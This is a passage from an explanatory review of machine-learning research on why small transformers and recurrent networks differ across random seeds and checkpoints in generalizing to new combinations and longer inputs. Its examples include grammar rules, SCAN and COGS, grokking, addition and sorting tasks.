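| Run B | 0% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 100% | 80 + 60 + 70 + 60 + 70 = 340 | 340 / 5 = 68 points |

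Both runs finish at 100%, so a researcher who tested only the final model could not tell them apart. If a run climbs from 0% to 100% without falling back, its changes always add up to 100 points. Averaged over the 150 checkpoints of a 300,000-step run, that gives a total variation below 1 point, while a run that moves by 30 points at every checkpoint scores 30. A run that stays at 0% throughout scores zero, so a low total variation indicates that accuracy is steady, but not which rule the model follows.

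Qin and colleagues plotted total variation against final accuracy for 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of statements, and the points formed a horseshoe. All the steady runs ended at 0% or 100%, and runs that fluctuated more tended to end further from both extremes. The definition of total variation doesn't require this result, since a run that stayed at 60% throughout would also count as steady. When one type of statement dominated, most steady runs followed the rule that type favors. With mixed data, such as 10% right-branching statements, the steady runs split between the two rules, and more runs failed to settle.

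The clusters are less clean than those in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where final accuracy alone separated successful runs from failed ones. On the grammar tasks, accuracies are clearly bimodal only after excluding the unsettled runs, whose final scores depend on when training stops. Even a steadily decreasing learning rate did not settle all of them. Before the swings, every run on the standard question data scored 0% out of distribution around the time the training loss converged. Any move to the hierarchical rule, a late switch called structural grokking, came afterwards.

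The variety of sentence structures mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees in the copying data. A syntax tree shows how a sentence's phrases nest, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. The researchers kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements and varied only the number of distinct trees among the statements.

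With fewer than five trees, training was steady but the models did not learn a general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentence structures they had copied in training and to similar ones, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on very different structures. With 5 to 20 trees, accuracy fluctuated strongly. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and the other 1% varied in structure, except that the runs with the most variety settled on the linear rule. More variety therefore made a run more likely to apply one rule to all structures, and the proportion of center-embedded sentences influenced which rule it learned.

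### Both rules inside one network

Accuracy between 0% and 100% could mean that a model has learned some third, muddled procedure, or that it contains working versions of both rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for the rules by pruning, a form of ablation in which a search procedure chooses which parts of a network to switch off. They attached an on-off gate to each of the 48 attention heads in a trained model, kept the weights fixed, and trained only the gates, with a penalty for each head kept.

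They ran the search with three different goals on a question-formation model after 15,000 steps, when its out-of-distribution accuracy was 30%. The first search kept the heads needed for the ambiguous training data. The second looked for heads that answer correctly on 100 unambiguous sentences. The third looked for heads that answer correctly on the training data but wrongly on the unambiguous sentences.

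The search on training data removed about 80% of the heads, kept in-distribution accuracy, and left out-of-distribution accuracy at 23%. The search for correct answers on unambiguous sentences found a subnetwork that scored 100% out of distribution. The search for wrong answers found one that scored 0% out of distribution and 100% in distribution, as the linear rule would. A single model with mediocre accuracy contained subnetworks for both rules.

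Repeated every 1,000 steps, the search first found the linear subnetwork at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5% out of distribution. The search kept finding both for most of the rest of training, even as the full model moved toward the hierarchical rule.

Because the search uses test sentences to choose heads, it might assemble a rule that the network did not previously contain. Two controls make this less likely. The search failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a linear subnetwork in models whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, even after Ahuja and colleagues tried 128 combinations of search settings. When the extra examples fitted only the linear rule, the search did not find the hierarchical subnetwork. Ambiguous data therefore seem to allow both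 subnetworks to form.

Coexistence would explain how accuracy out of distribution can vary so much while accuracy in distribution stays the same. A small shift in the balance between the two sets of heads could change the answers to all the unambiguous sentences without affecting the ambiguous ones, which both rules answer correctly. But the account doesn't cover models with one attention head per layer, where the searches found neither subnetwork on average. These models still scored about 70% out of distribution, better than models with four heads per layer. They have only six heads in total, which leave little for a search to separate, so this failure is weak evidence that the rules were absent.

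Ahuja and colleagues argue that transformers end up favoring the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar is often the simpler explanation of whole sentences, even though the linear rule looks simpler for the one word that moves. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity does not explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule late in training, or why they learn it only with some seeds.

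### What SCAN and COGS reported about seeds

Researchers had tested recombination for years before these experiments, mostly to see whether neural networks could do it at all. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The paper tested recurrent networks, not transformers, in 180 configurations with five random initializations each.

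When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best configuration averaged 99.8% accuracy on new commands. When the test commands needed 24 to 48 actions and the training commands at most 22, the best average was 20.8%. In a third test, the training data contained one verb only by itself, along with all the combined commands for the other verbs. The best configuration then reached 90.3% on new combinations of "turn left" but 1.2% on new combinations of "jump". They attribute the difference to the fact that the action for turning left also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw it in varied contexts. The action for jumping occurred only in response to the command "jump" by itself.

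These scores are averages over the five initializations, and the paper reports little about how much individual runs differed, though there was not much room for variation where the average is 1.2%. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018), a follow-up with the same kind of network, reports the spread over five runs. Its test commands were withheld from training but contained only well-practiced words. "Opposite right" means turning right twice before acting, and "around right" means turning right and then acting, repeated four times.

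| Commands withheld from training | Mean accuracy on them | Standard deviation, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 98.4% | 0.5 points |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% | 17.7 points |
| any verb + "right" | 23.5% | 8.1 points |
| any verb + "around right" | 2.5% | 2.7 points |

The runs differed most where the average was near the middle, partly because scores close to 0% or 100% cannot vary much. Still, a standard deviation of 18 points on a test that uses only familiar words is about as large as what Weber and colleagues found on longer inputs with a similar architecture. The networks were nearly perfect on "jump around right" after seeing "around right" with a single other verb, so the failures came from combinations they had never seen with any verb. An earlier hint of differences between seeds appears in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which cites an experiment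 by Liska and colleagues. They trained identical recurrent networks from different initial weights, and only a small number learned to compose functions.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests transformers, among other models, on a task closer to English. The model translates a sentence into a logical formula. For "A cat smiled", the formula means that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. The training set has systematic gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

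Each architecture had five runs, with seeds that set both the initial weights and the order of examples. On ordinary test sentences, the architectures scored 96–99% with little variation. On the gaps, transformers averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 6 points. One-directional recurrent networks averaged 32%, also with a standard deviation of 6 points, and bidirectional ones averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 8 points.

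The standard deviation of 6 points is small compared with the spread in the addition results, but it describes an average over 21 different tests, which hides much of the variation. Kim and Linzen report that accuracy on the individual tests varied greatly between runs, except where it was close to zero. The transformer was also stable at turning active sentences into passive ones, with all five runs scoring nearly 100%. If about 17 tests varied independently and by equal amounts, an overall standard deviation of 6 points would require a standard deviation of about 30 points on each of them. The true figure is lower if runs that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

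The tests on which every run failed required new sentence structures. A model that had seen "Noah ate the cake on the plate" could not interpret "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Every architecture failed on sentences nested more deeply than those in training, apart from a few successes at the first new depth. Making the transformer five times larger did not help, and if anything average accuracy fell and the spread between runs grew. Giving 100 examples of each new word instead of one greatly improved results on the word tests, but this change could not apply to the structure tests.

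The failure on modified subjects resembles that of the question-formation models that had no center-embedded statements to copy. In both cases, the training data contained no subjects with the relevant kind of modifier, and every seed failed. The comparison is loose because the COGS transformers also used sequence-to-sequence training, which Ahuja and colleagues found to be much worse for hierarchical generalization even when the data include center-embedded statements. Either the missing examples or the training objective could explain the zero scores on COGS.

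### How much comes from the way the test is built

The required answer format can also lower scores. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of the logical notation in COGS strongly affect models' scores, so a low score doesn't only reflect how well a model combines meanings. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the choice of training and test combinations explains much of the disagreement in the literature.

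The models receive a list of operations and a string of letters and must output the result of applying the operations in order. They are tested on sequences of operations absent from training. "Direct" models learn only from final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learn to write the result after each operation. Most of the models were small three-layer transformers. They reached 100% accuracy in training and 90–100% on new strings with sequences of operations seen in training.

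The first factor is composition equivalence, which means that two different sequences of operations can have the same overall effect. Suppose "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one, turning z into a. Sorting "cab" gives "abc", and shifting that gives "bcd". Shifting "cab" first gives "dbc", and sorting that also gives "bcd". The two orders can give different results only when the string contains a z. Among strings of six different letters, 77% contain no z (20 out of 26), so a model that has learned only one order could answer 77% of the test strings for the other order correctly by treating the two orders as the same.

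To remove this help, Pruthi and colleagues built one dataset from six random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two sequences had the same effect. Direct models then scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six. Adding an empty operation, which leaves its input unchanged, raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The sequences "A, empty, B" and "A, B, empty" have the same effect, so the overall function had already appeared in training. Training had to include four or five of the seven positions of the empty operation before the models handled the others.

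Pruthi and colleagues built sequences from six ordinary string operations, including sort and shift, and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training set. They ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings and counted two as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of the strings. Direct models scored 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent, 10% when half of them did and 78% when all did. These scores depend on the loose definition of equivalence. When Pruthi and colleagues required agreement on 95% of strings, models scored 84% even when no test sequence counted as having an equivalent, which they attribute to the weaker similarities that remained.

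The second factor is module coverage, meaning how similarly the operations are distributed over positions and neighbors in training and test. For positions, the measure is

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

where k is the length of the sequence, T_j is the operation at position j, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose that there are only two operations, that each comes first in half of the test sequences, and that "sort" comes first in 90% of the training sequences. The divergence for the first position is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If "shift" never came first in training, it would be infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as this measure rose, for direct and step-by-step models alike. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the trained length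 but lost accuracy at lengths further from it, where the distribution of operations also shifted.

The two factors are not independent, as Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge, so they are hard to separate completely. Under the loose definition, the sequences of six string operations fell into only 14 groups, and members of a group tended to end in the same operations. Withholding a whole group from training can therefore withhold those endings too, leaving a gap in coverage.

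They also tested a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on predicting the output of short programs. They used six programs for each of nine functions. Fine-tuning on four of a function's six programs substantially improved accuracy on the other two, while fine-tuning that left a function out entirely improved accuracy on it very little. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this pattern. Outside the synthetic setting, they could not control other features of the programs, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

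Other recent experiments also suggest that coverage matters. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), GPT-2-like models had to chain two facts, for example to find the birthplace of a book's author. Accuracy stayed near zero for facts that never appeared in such chains during training. When the training data also presented those facts in the format of the second step, accuracy rose to 100% after a delay. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), small transformers scored about 40–60% out of distribution whether they had one layer or ten, and 35–47% when the training data contained only one basic element to combine.

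### What the explanations leave open

Test construction can explain why one study reports near-perfect recombination and another reports none, even for the same architecture, but not why seeds differ when the training and test sets are identical. Pruthi and colleagues average every score over five seeds, so they account only for variability between splits. Their argument also concerns new sequences of operations, which they distinguish from new inputs to a single fixed task such as question formation. The grammar tests already exclude sentences on which the linear rule gives the right answer, so a high score on them cannot come from that shortcut.

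The composition of the training data explains more of the difference between runs, since it changes how many seeds end with each rule and how many never settle. It does not predict the outcome for a particular seed, because some mixtures split the steady runs between the rules, and two models trained on the same sentences can then finish at opposite extremes. Qin and colleagues changed the initial weights and the order of the examples together, so they could not tell from their 50 seeds which of the two leads a run to one rule. Zhou and colleagues had at least tried to separate these effects for addition. Qin and colleagues also used a vocabulary of 72 words, and they caution that their findings may not hold at larger scale or in models that learn many tasks at once.

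## Does the outcome depend on when training stops?

The outcome often depends on when training stops. On small tasks, in-distribution accuracy usually gets close to 100% early in training and stays there. Out-of-distribution accuracy can still rise, collapse or swing for thousands of steps afterwards, as it did in the grammar runs that never settled on one rule. In some experiments, stopping when in-distribution accuracy levels off roughly halves the score on new combinations compared with training longer. In others, continuing to train eventually destroys the model's ability to handle longer inputs.

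### Many weight settings fit the same data

In an example from Musat (2025), *The Geometry of Grokking*, a model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, so the perfect solutions form a line that includes (0, 2), (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). Only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. With weights (0, 2), the model's answer to 3 + 5 is 10.

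Musat started training from (−1, 1). The loss gradient moves both weights by the same amount, so within about ten steps they were near (0, 2), where the loss is almost zero. After that, weight decay caused nearly all of the change. It shrinks large weights faster than small ones, and whenever their sum falls below 2, the loss gradient raises both equally. The weights therefore moved along the line where they sum to 2 and, after a few hundred steps, reached (1, 1), the point on that line closest to zero. The model's answer to 3 + 5 went from 10 through 9 to 8 while the training loss hardly changed.

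*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a general version of this result for very small weight decay λ. Training first follows the path it would take without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights start to drift along the set of solutions in the direction that most reduces their overall size, so halving λ roughly doubles the time before the drift starts. The proof excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would grow forever. Predicting the next digit of a sum is such a task, so the theorem is only a rough guide to the addition models.

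Boursier and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not show that the drift improves results on new data. In Musat's example, the smallest weights happen to be the correct ones. If the intended task had been to double the second number, the same training example would have fitted it, and the drift would have made a perfect model wrong.

The parameters keep moving even without weight decay. Training estimates the gradient from small random batches, and *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) shows that the noise in these estimates by itself causes a slow drift along the set of solutions that fit the training data.

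### Addition accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues tested their addition models throughout the 50,000 training steps on sums of 30, 50, 70 and 90 digits, with ten runs for each of four position encodings. Only the 30-digit sums were in distribution, and accuracy on those was nearly perfect early on. The training loss was also close to zero after 10,000 steps, so neither measure could improve much in the remaining 40,000.

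Accuracy on the long sums kept changing during that time. With FIRE, it generally rose despite fluctuations between checkpoints. With rotary encoding, KerpleLog or no encoding, it was more volatile, and in some cases it rose suddenly while in-distribution accuracy stayed the same. Averaged over ten FIRE runs, mistakes on 100-digit sums were spread about evenly over the digits, but some checkpoints tended to fail at particular positions.

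### Adding related tasks with longer inputs

*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found similar swings in models that learned several tasks at once. The main task was addition with reversed digits, on numbers of up to 16 digits. The same model also trained on two simpler tasks, with numbers of up to 32 digits. One adds each column and ignores the carries, and the other marks the columns that receive a carry. For 3560 + 9410, which is 653 + 149 reversed, the answers are 2970 and 0110. Adding these two column by column, again without carrying, gives the correct sum, 2080 (802 reversed). The training data therefore covered the parts of addition for numbers of up to 32 digits, but complete addition only for numbers of up to 16.

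Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. With the extra tasks, models from some of the five seeds could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, and others did noticeably worse. Cai and colleagues used the same data for every seed, so they attribute the differences between runs entirely to the initial weights.

They also tracked accuracy during training. It rose quickly and stayed high on sums of up to 16 digits, and it remained low on sums of more than 32 digits. On sums of 17 to 32 digits it fluctuated strongly, so even with fixed initial weights and data, the method's apparent success depended on which checkpoint they tested.

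The same approach worked for copying. A model trained to copy strings of up to 16 characters could copy longer ones if it also trained on strings of up to 32 characters to find a given piece and return the character after it. Another main task was to reverse a string and swap upper and lower case, so that "fVOB" becomes "bovF". Its extra tasks were reversing alone and swapping case alone. Here too, only some seeds succeeded. Training on an extra task with longer inputs was not enough by itself, since copying did not improve when the extra task was reversing strings, and addition did not improve when it was copying the first number.

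To see what changed between checkpoints, Cai and colleagues ablated each of the model's 36 attention heads in turn and measured how much accuracy each task lost. In most of the related pairs, the two tasks relied on more similar sets of heads at checkpoints where the main task's accuracy on long inputs was closer to the extra task's. This is a correlation, since they did not test whether forcing the tasks to share heads improves accuracy.

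They also fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small open language model from Hugging Face, on short additions and short maze problems, starting from checkpoints saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of its pretraining on text and code. Performance on longer inputs improved steadily with later checkpoints. The extra training that helped here was on other material, before training on the task began.

### Late gains: grokking and structural grokking

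Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. As Boursier and colleagues recount, Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022 for a two-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). The network soon fitted its training examples, but its accuracy on other examples stayed low until much later, when it jumped to nearly 100%.

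The weight-decay account fits this case fairly well. When Musat trained small networks on modular addition, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely during the delayed improvement. That direction shrinks the weights while keeping the loss at zero. However, weight decay may not be essential, since Boursier and colleagues cite experiments in which grokking occurred without it, though later and less abruptly.

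The test examples in that experiment came from the same addition table as the training examples, so an ordinary in-distribution test would show that the network had not yet learned the task. Qin and colleagues distinguish this classic form of grokking from structural grokking, the late switch to the hierarchical rule in the grammar tasks, which only an out-of-distribution test can detect.

Earlier studies stopped training when in-distribution accuracy leveled off and concluded that transformers do not learn the hierarchical rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers of 2 to 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth. When in-distribution accuracy leveled off, their best models averaged less than 40% accuracy out of distribution on question formation and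 less than 50% on tense inflection. By the end of training, these averages had risen to somewhat under 90% and 80%. Murty and colleagues named this late improvement structural grokking. The models also improved late in training on a third task, closing nested brackets in arrangements absent from the training data.

Depth influenced whether the late improvement happened. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest models. Murty and colleagues counted a seed as successful if its accuracy crossed 80% at any point in training. This rule is generous for runs as unstable as some that Qin and colleagues observed, because a run that reaches 85% once and ends at 30% still counts as a success.

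Weight norms grew in every model, whether or not it learned the hierarchical rule, so shrinking weights do not explain the late improvement. A measure of how closely a model's internal computation resembles a tree was more informative, and was highest at the depth that worked best. The two kinds of grokking may therefore have different causes.

### A sudden move to unlimited lengths

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied a late gain whose mechanism is easier to follow. They trained a small recurrent network on parity, with an answer after every bit. The training data contained every string of up to 10 bits. The trained network remained correct on strings of up to 10,000 bits, the longest they tested.

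After the network reads a string, its internal state is a vector of 100 numbers. Van Rossem and Saxe drew a diagram with one node for each distinct vector and arrows showing which node each possible next bit leads to. The correct procedure needs only two nodes, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. From either node, a 1 leads to the other node and a 0 leads back to the same one.

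At first the diagram had a few nodes and gave random answers. As the network fitted the data, the diagram grew into a tree with a separate node for every string, which amounts to memorization. When the training loss reached zero, nodes began to merge, until every arrow led back to an existing node. The error on longer strings then dropped for all lengths at the same time, because a longer string could no longer lead to an unfamiliar state.

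Nodes merge because the network's output changes smoothly with its state. The strings 00 and 11 both contain an even number of ones, so any further bits lead to the same correct answers after both. If the network is already right after 11 and still somewhat wrong after 00, moving the second state closer to the first also improves its answers. Gradient descent can therefore bring the two states together even though nothing in the loss rewards having fewer states. From a simplified model of this process, van Rossem and Saxe derived an approximate condition for a merger:

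C < N · G^(n − m)

Here m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the two strings' shortest continuation in the data, N is the number of continuations, and C is a constant that depends on the network. G is less than 1 and measures how much the network initially shrinks the distance between two states when it reads a bit, so smaller initial weights mean a smaller G. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the right-hand side is N · 2^m, which is 64 times as large for eight-bit strings as for two-bit strings with the same N. More data and smaller initial weights make mergers more likely, and longer strings merge first. To merge, two strings must also have the same correct answers after every continuation, as all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment did.

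In the experiments, accuracy on strings of 100 bits jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100% when there was enough data and the initial weights were small. Every run fitted the training set, including those that stayed at 50%. Training until the loss reaches zero is therefore not enough, because the amount of data and the initial weights determine whether the later mergers happen.

Transformers do not carry a single state from one token to the next, so the explanation does not directly apply to them. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and counted the distinct patterns in its attention and its hidden vectors. The attention patterns first became more varied and then merged, much like the states of the recurrent network, but the hidden vectors showed no clear merging. Modular subtraction problems all have the same length, so the experiment doesn't show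 whether merging attention patterns would help a transformer with longer inputs.

### Late losses

In more recent experiments on ordinary text, further training made a model worse on longer inputs, the reverse of grokking. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, tested checkpoints of Mamba-2, a modern recurrent architecture, after training on 4.25 to 34 billion tokens. The model had 85 million weights and trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Early checkpoints still predicted well on longer sequences, but after about 13 billion tokens the model began to fail on them. That is 7.5 times the amount of data recommended for this model under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard rule for matching data to model size.

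Their explanation is that the internal state starts from zero in each training sequence, so the model only sees states that can arise within 1,024 tokens. With enough training it overfits to those states, and longer texts produce states it hasn't seen. The parity network doesn't have this problem after its states merge, because longer strings lead back to familiar states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the explanation by starting training sequences from the final state of a different sequence. In Mamba-2 models pretrained on 2,000-token sequences, 500 steps of this training, about 0.1% of the original amount, were enough to extend good predictions to 128,000 tokens.

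In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in transformers. They trained models with 400 million weights on passages of 2,000 tokens, then used the RULER benchmark to test how well the models recalled information from texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. With weight decay, which is the usual practice, performance peaked between about 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, but by the end of training it had fallen to almost half that peak. The decline was much smaller with a modified form of dropout that keeps the average and spread of each layer's inputs steady.

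These results are hard to reconcile with any simple rule about regularization. Weight decay speeds up grokking and slightly raised the odds of success in the addition experiments of Zhou and colleagues, but here it sped up the loss of the ability. Dropout helped here, but heavy dropout badly hurt addition. The contradiction may have several causes, since the experiments differ in task and model size, and Vasylenko and colleagues argue that the position of dropout within the network also matters. The results fit the warning from Boursier and colleagues that a drift toward smaller weights need not improve answers on new data.

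### Which checkpoint to keep

Researchers usually choose a checkpoint by in-distribution validation, meaning its accuracy or loss on held-out examples like those in the training data. A common version, early stopping, ends training when this score has not improved for a while. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed how badly this can work for compositional generalization.

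Their clearest example is COGS, on which Kim and Linzen's transformers had averaged 35% on new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues ran the original code with only early stopping turned off, accuracy rose to 65%. With a different scaling of the input vectors, a constant learning rate and one other change to the training settings, it reached 81%. In-distribution accuracy was 100% in all the variants they compared, so it could not show that training should continue or which settings were better.

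Some of the variation between seeds on COGS also came from the training setup. With early stopping, changing the seed in the original code from 1 to 2 lowered the final accuracy to 2.5%, and the type of graphics processor also changed the result. The final version from Csordás and colleagues, trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, was stable over several seeds. The low average that Kim and Linzen reported is therefore weaker evidence about what transformers can learn than it seemed.

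Longer training also helped on PCFG, a set of tasks that involve applying operations such as "reverse" and "copy" to lists. Extending training from 25 passes through the data to about 237 raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on longer inputs and from 72% to 87% on new combinations. But some larger models with relative position encodings suddenly dropped to 0% accuracy during training and never recovered. Making the models smaller usually prevented this.

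Loss can mislead even when it is measured on the right kind of test. On COGS and on CFQ, a benchmark of database questions, the loss on new combinations rose during training while accuracy also rose. The reason was that the loss on wrong answers grew more than the loss on correct answers fell. An invented example with ten test questions shows how this happens:

| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Average loss when correct | Average loss when wrong | Accuracy | Overall loss |
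|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Late | 7 | 0.1 | 8 | 70% | 2.5 |

A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss would choose the early one, although the late one answers three more questions correctly. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by accuracy.

They also recommend a separate validation set of out-of-distribution examples that are easier than the final test. COGS, SCAN and PCFG had none, so Csordás and colleagues had to examine results on the test set, which may make their 81% somewhat optimistic. Such a validation set is easy to build for longer inputs. A researcher could select checkpoints on 60-digit sums and report accuracy on 100-digit ones. It is harder to build when the new inputs could differ from the training data in several ways, because the best run on one kind of new input can be the worst on another,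 as Weber and colleagues found.

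## Why do some sorting models handle longer lists while others fail?

Longer lists of numbers from a fixed range contain more numbers that are close in value, and some sorting models never learned to tell such numbers apart. Gatmiry and colleagues trained many small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The models learned one of two algorithms, depending on their initial weights. Only one of the algorithms stayed almost perfectly accurate on lists up to 16 times as long. Unlike the grammar runs that never settled, none of the 775 runs in one experiment switched algorithms between steps 60,000 and 100,000, although 16 stopped solving the task.

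### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

The input is a list of 16 different integers between 1 and 256 in random order, followed by a separator token. The model then writes the same integers from smallest to largest. After writing 44, for example, it has to find the smallest number in the input larger than 44. Each step repeats this search, so a general rule for one step would work for a list of any length.

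A single attention head can do this search in principle, but Gatmiry and colleagues gave their models two layers with one head each. They left out position encodings and tested the models on lists of the same 256 numbers used in training, so the longer lists contained no unfamiliar positions or tokens. They trained the models on 4,096 newly generated lists at each of 60,000 steps, about 250 million lists in total.

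These models all sorted perfectly at the training length, but switching off the second attention layer split them into two groups. Some kept their accuracy and others fell to about 0%, with almost none in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. Switching off the first attention layer instead brought every model down to 0%. On longer lists, the two-stage models stayed nearly perfect up to 256 numbers, the longest possible list, while the single-stage models lost accuracy.

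In a single-stage model, the attention head usually puts most of its weight on the correct next number and some on slightly larger ones, so it passes on a mixture of candidates. Sometimes the largest weight falls on a wrong number and the model still gives the right answer. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the later feed-forward networks pick the correct number out of the mixture, though they did not test this directly.

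In a two-stage model, the second attention layer repeats the search using information from the first. At typical distances between neighboring numbers, the first layer puts most weight on the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second does so about 99.5% of the time.

*Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022) had also found two-step processing in transformers trained to sort objects by shape, color and texture. Models with two single-head layers learned the task, with each layer performing a different stage of processing, and extrapolated to longer sequences with some loss of accuracy. A one-layer model failed to learn the task. In the number-sorting experiments, one layer is enough for the training lists, so a two-layer model can fit them without using its second layer.

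### Longer lists are more crowded

Suppose the program draws K different numbers from the range 1 to N. The probability that a given pair of neighbors in the sorted list is consecutive, like 44 and 45, is K/N. There are C(N, K) possible lists, where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from N. Merging a consecutive pair into one number leaves a list of K − 1 numbers from a range of N − 1, so the given pair is consecutive in C(N − 1, K − 1) of the lists. Dividing C(N − 1, K − 1) by C(N, K) gives K/N.

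The average gap between neighbors is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 256, the table gives both quantities and the probability that a given number begins a run of six consecutive numbers, assuming at least five larger numbers follow it in the list.

| List length K | Given pair is consecutive | Average gap | Given number begins a run of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/16 | 15.1 | 1 in 2 million |
| 64 | 1/4 | 4.0 | 1 in 1,200 |
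| 128 | 1/2 | 2.0 | 1 in 33 |
| 256 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Consecutive pairs are common in training. A list of 16 has 15 neighboring pairs, of which about 0.94 are consecutive on average, so a model that got all of them wrong could not have reached 100%. Long runs of close numbers are rare enough that a model can do almost perfectly on the training distribution without handling them, but at length 128 they appear in nearly every list.

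Single-stage models fail on runs of consecutive integers even when the list is no longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues found that two-stage models could sort shuffled lists of 16 consecutive integers but single-stage models could not. A random draw would produce such a list about twice in 10²³ attempts.

On 32 consecutive integers, single-stage models trained on lists of 32 still chose the next number correctly 89% of the time. If the errors were independent, such a model would sort only about 3% of these lists completely, since 0.89³¹ is about 0.03. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where runs of consecutive integers are much more common, made no errors on 64 consecutive integers.

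A simplified attention head shows why crowding is a problem. Suppose its score falls by 0.2 for every unit of distance above the current number, and the numbers in the list are evenly spaced with many larger ones still to come. With a gap of g, each number gets e^(−0.2g) times the weight of the one before it, so the correct number gets a share 1 − e^(−0.2g) of the attention. That share is 95% at a gap of 15, 33% at a gap of 2 and 18% at a gap of 1. A head that nearly copies a single number at the training length therefore mixes many numbers in a long list. Steeper scores would solve the problem, but sorting the training lists seldom requires them.

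### Spreading attention and small scoring errors

Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) had already seen both parts of this failure in *Neural Execution Engines*. They trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers, and accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. The models had trouble distinguishing close numbers such as 53 and 54. Separately, their attention became blurred after the eighth output number, and they often repeated the same number. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems by pointing out that longer lists contain more close numbers.

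Attention would spread out over longer lists even if the gaps between scores stayed the same. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if all the scores lie within a range of width δ, no item among n can receive more than e^δ/n of the weight at a softmax temperature of 1. They trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at that size but spread toward equal weights as they repeatedly doubled the set.

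The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, but the sorting lists contain only distinct numbers and so cannot be longer than 256. Two-stage models can therefore be nearly perfect at every possible length without contradicting the theorem. Spreading over more items also cannot explain why single-stage models fail on 16 consecutive integers, since those lists are as long as the training lists.

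Scoring errors can cause mistakes even when attention is perfectly sharp. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained 20 networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, where each item also belonged to one of ten classes. Scores rose with priority, but each network also scored some classes slightly higher than others at the same priority. The gap between the most and least favored classes was equivalent to 0.19% to 0.60% of the priority range.

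If priorities are spread evenly, neighboring items in a set of 16 are about 0.06 apart, so such an error almost never changes the answer. In a set of 4,096 they are about 0.00024 apart, and the network often picks an item from the favored class over a better one. Mohsenvand made the networks attend only to the top-scoring item, so attention could not spread across several items, but they were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096. This kind of error alone predicted each network's accuracy at that size to within half a point. His networks scored up to 18.5 points below the published ones they were meant to reproduce, so the exact accuracy matters less than the cause.

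### How two layers share the search

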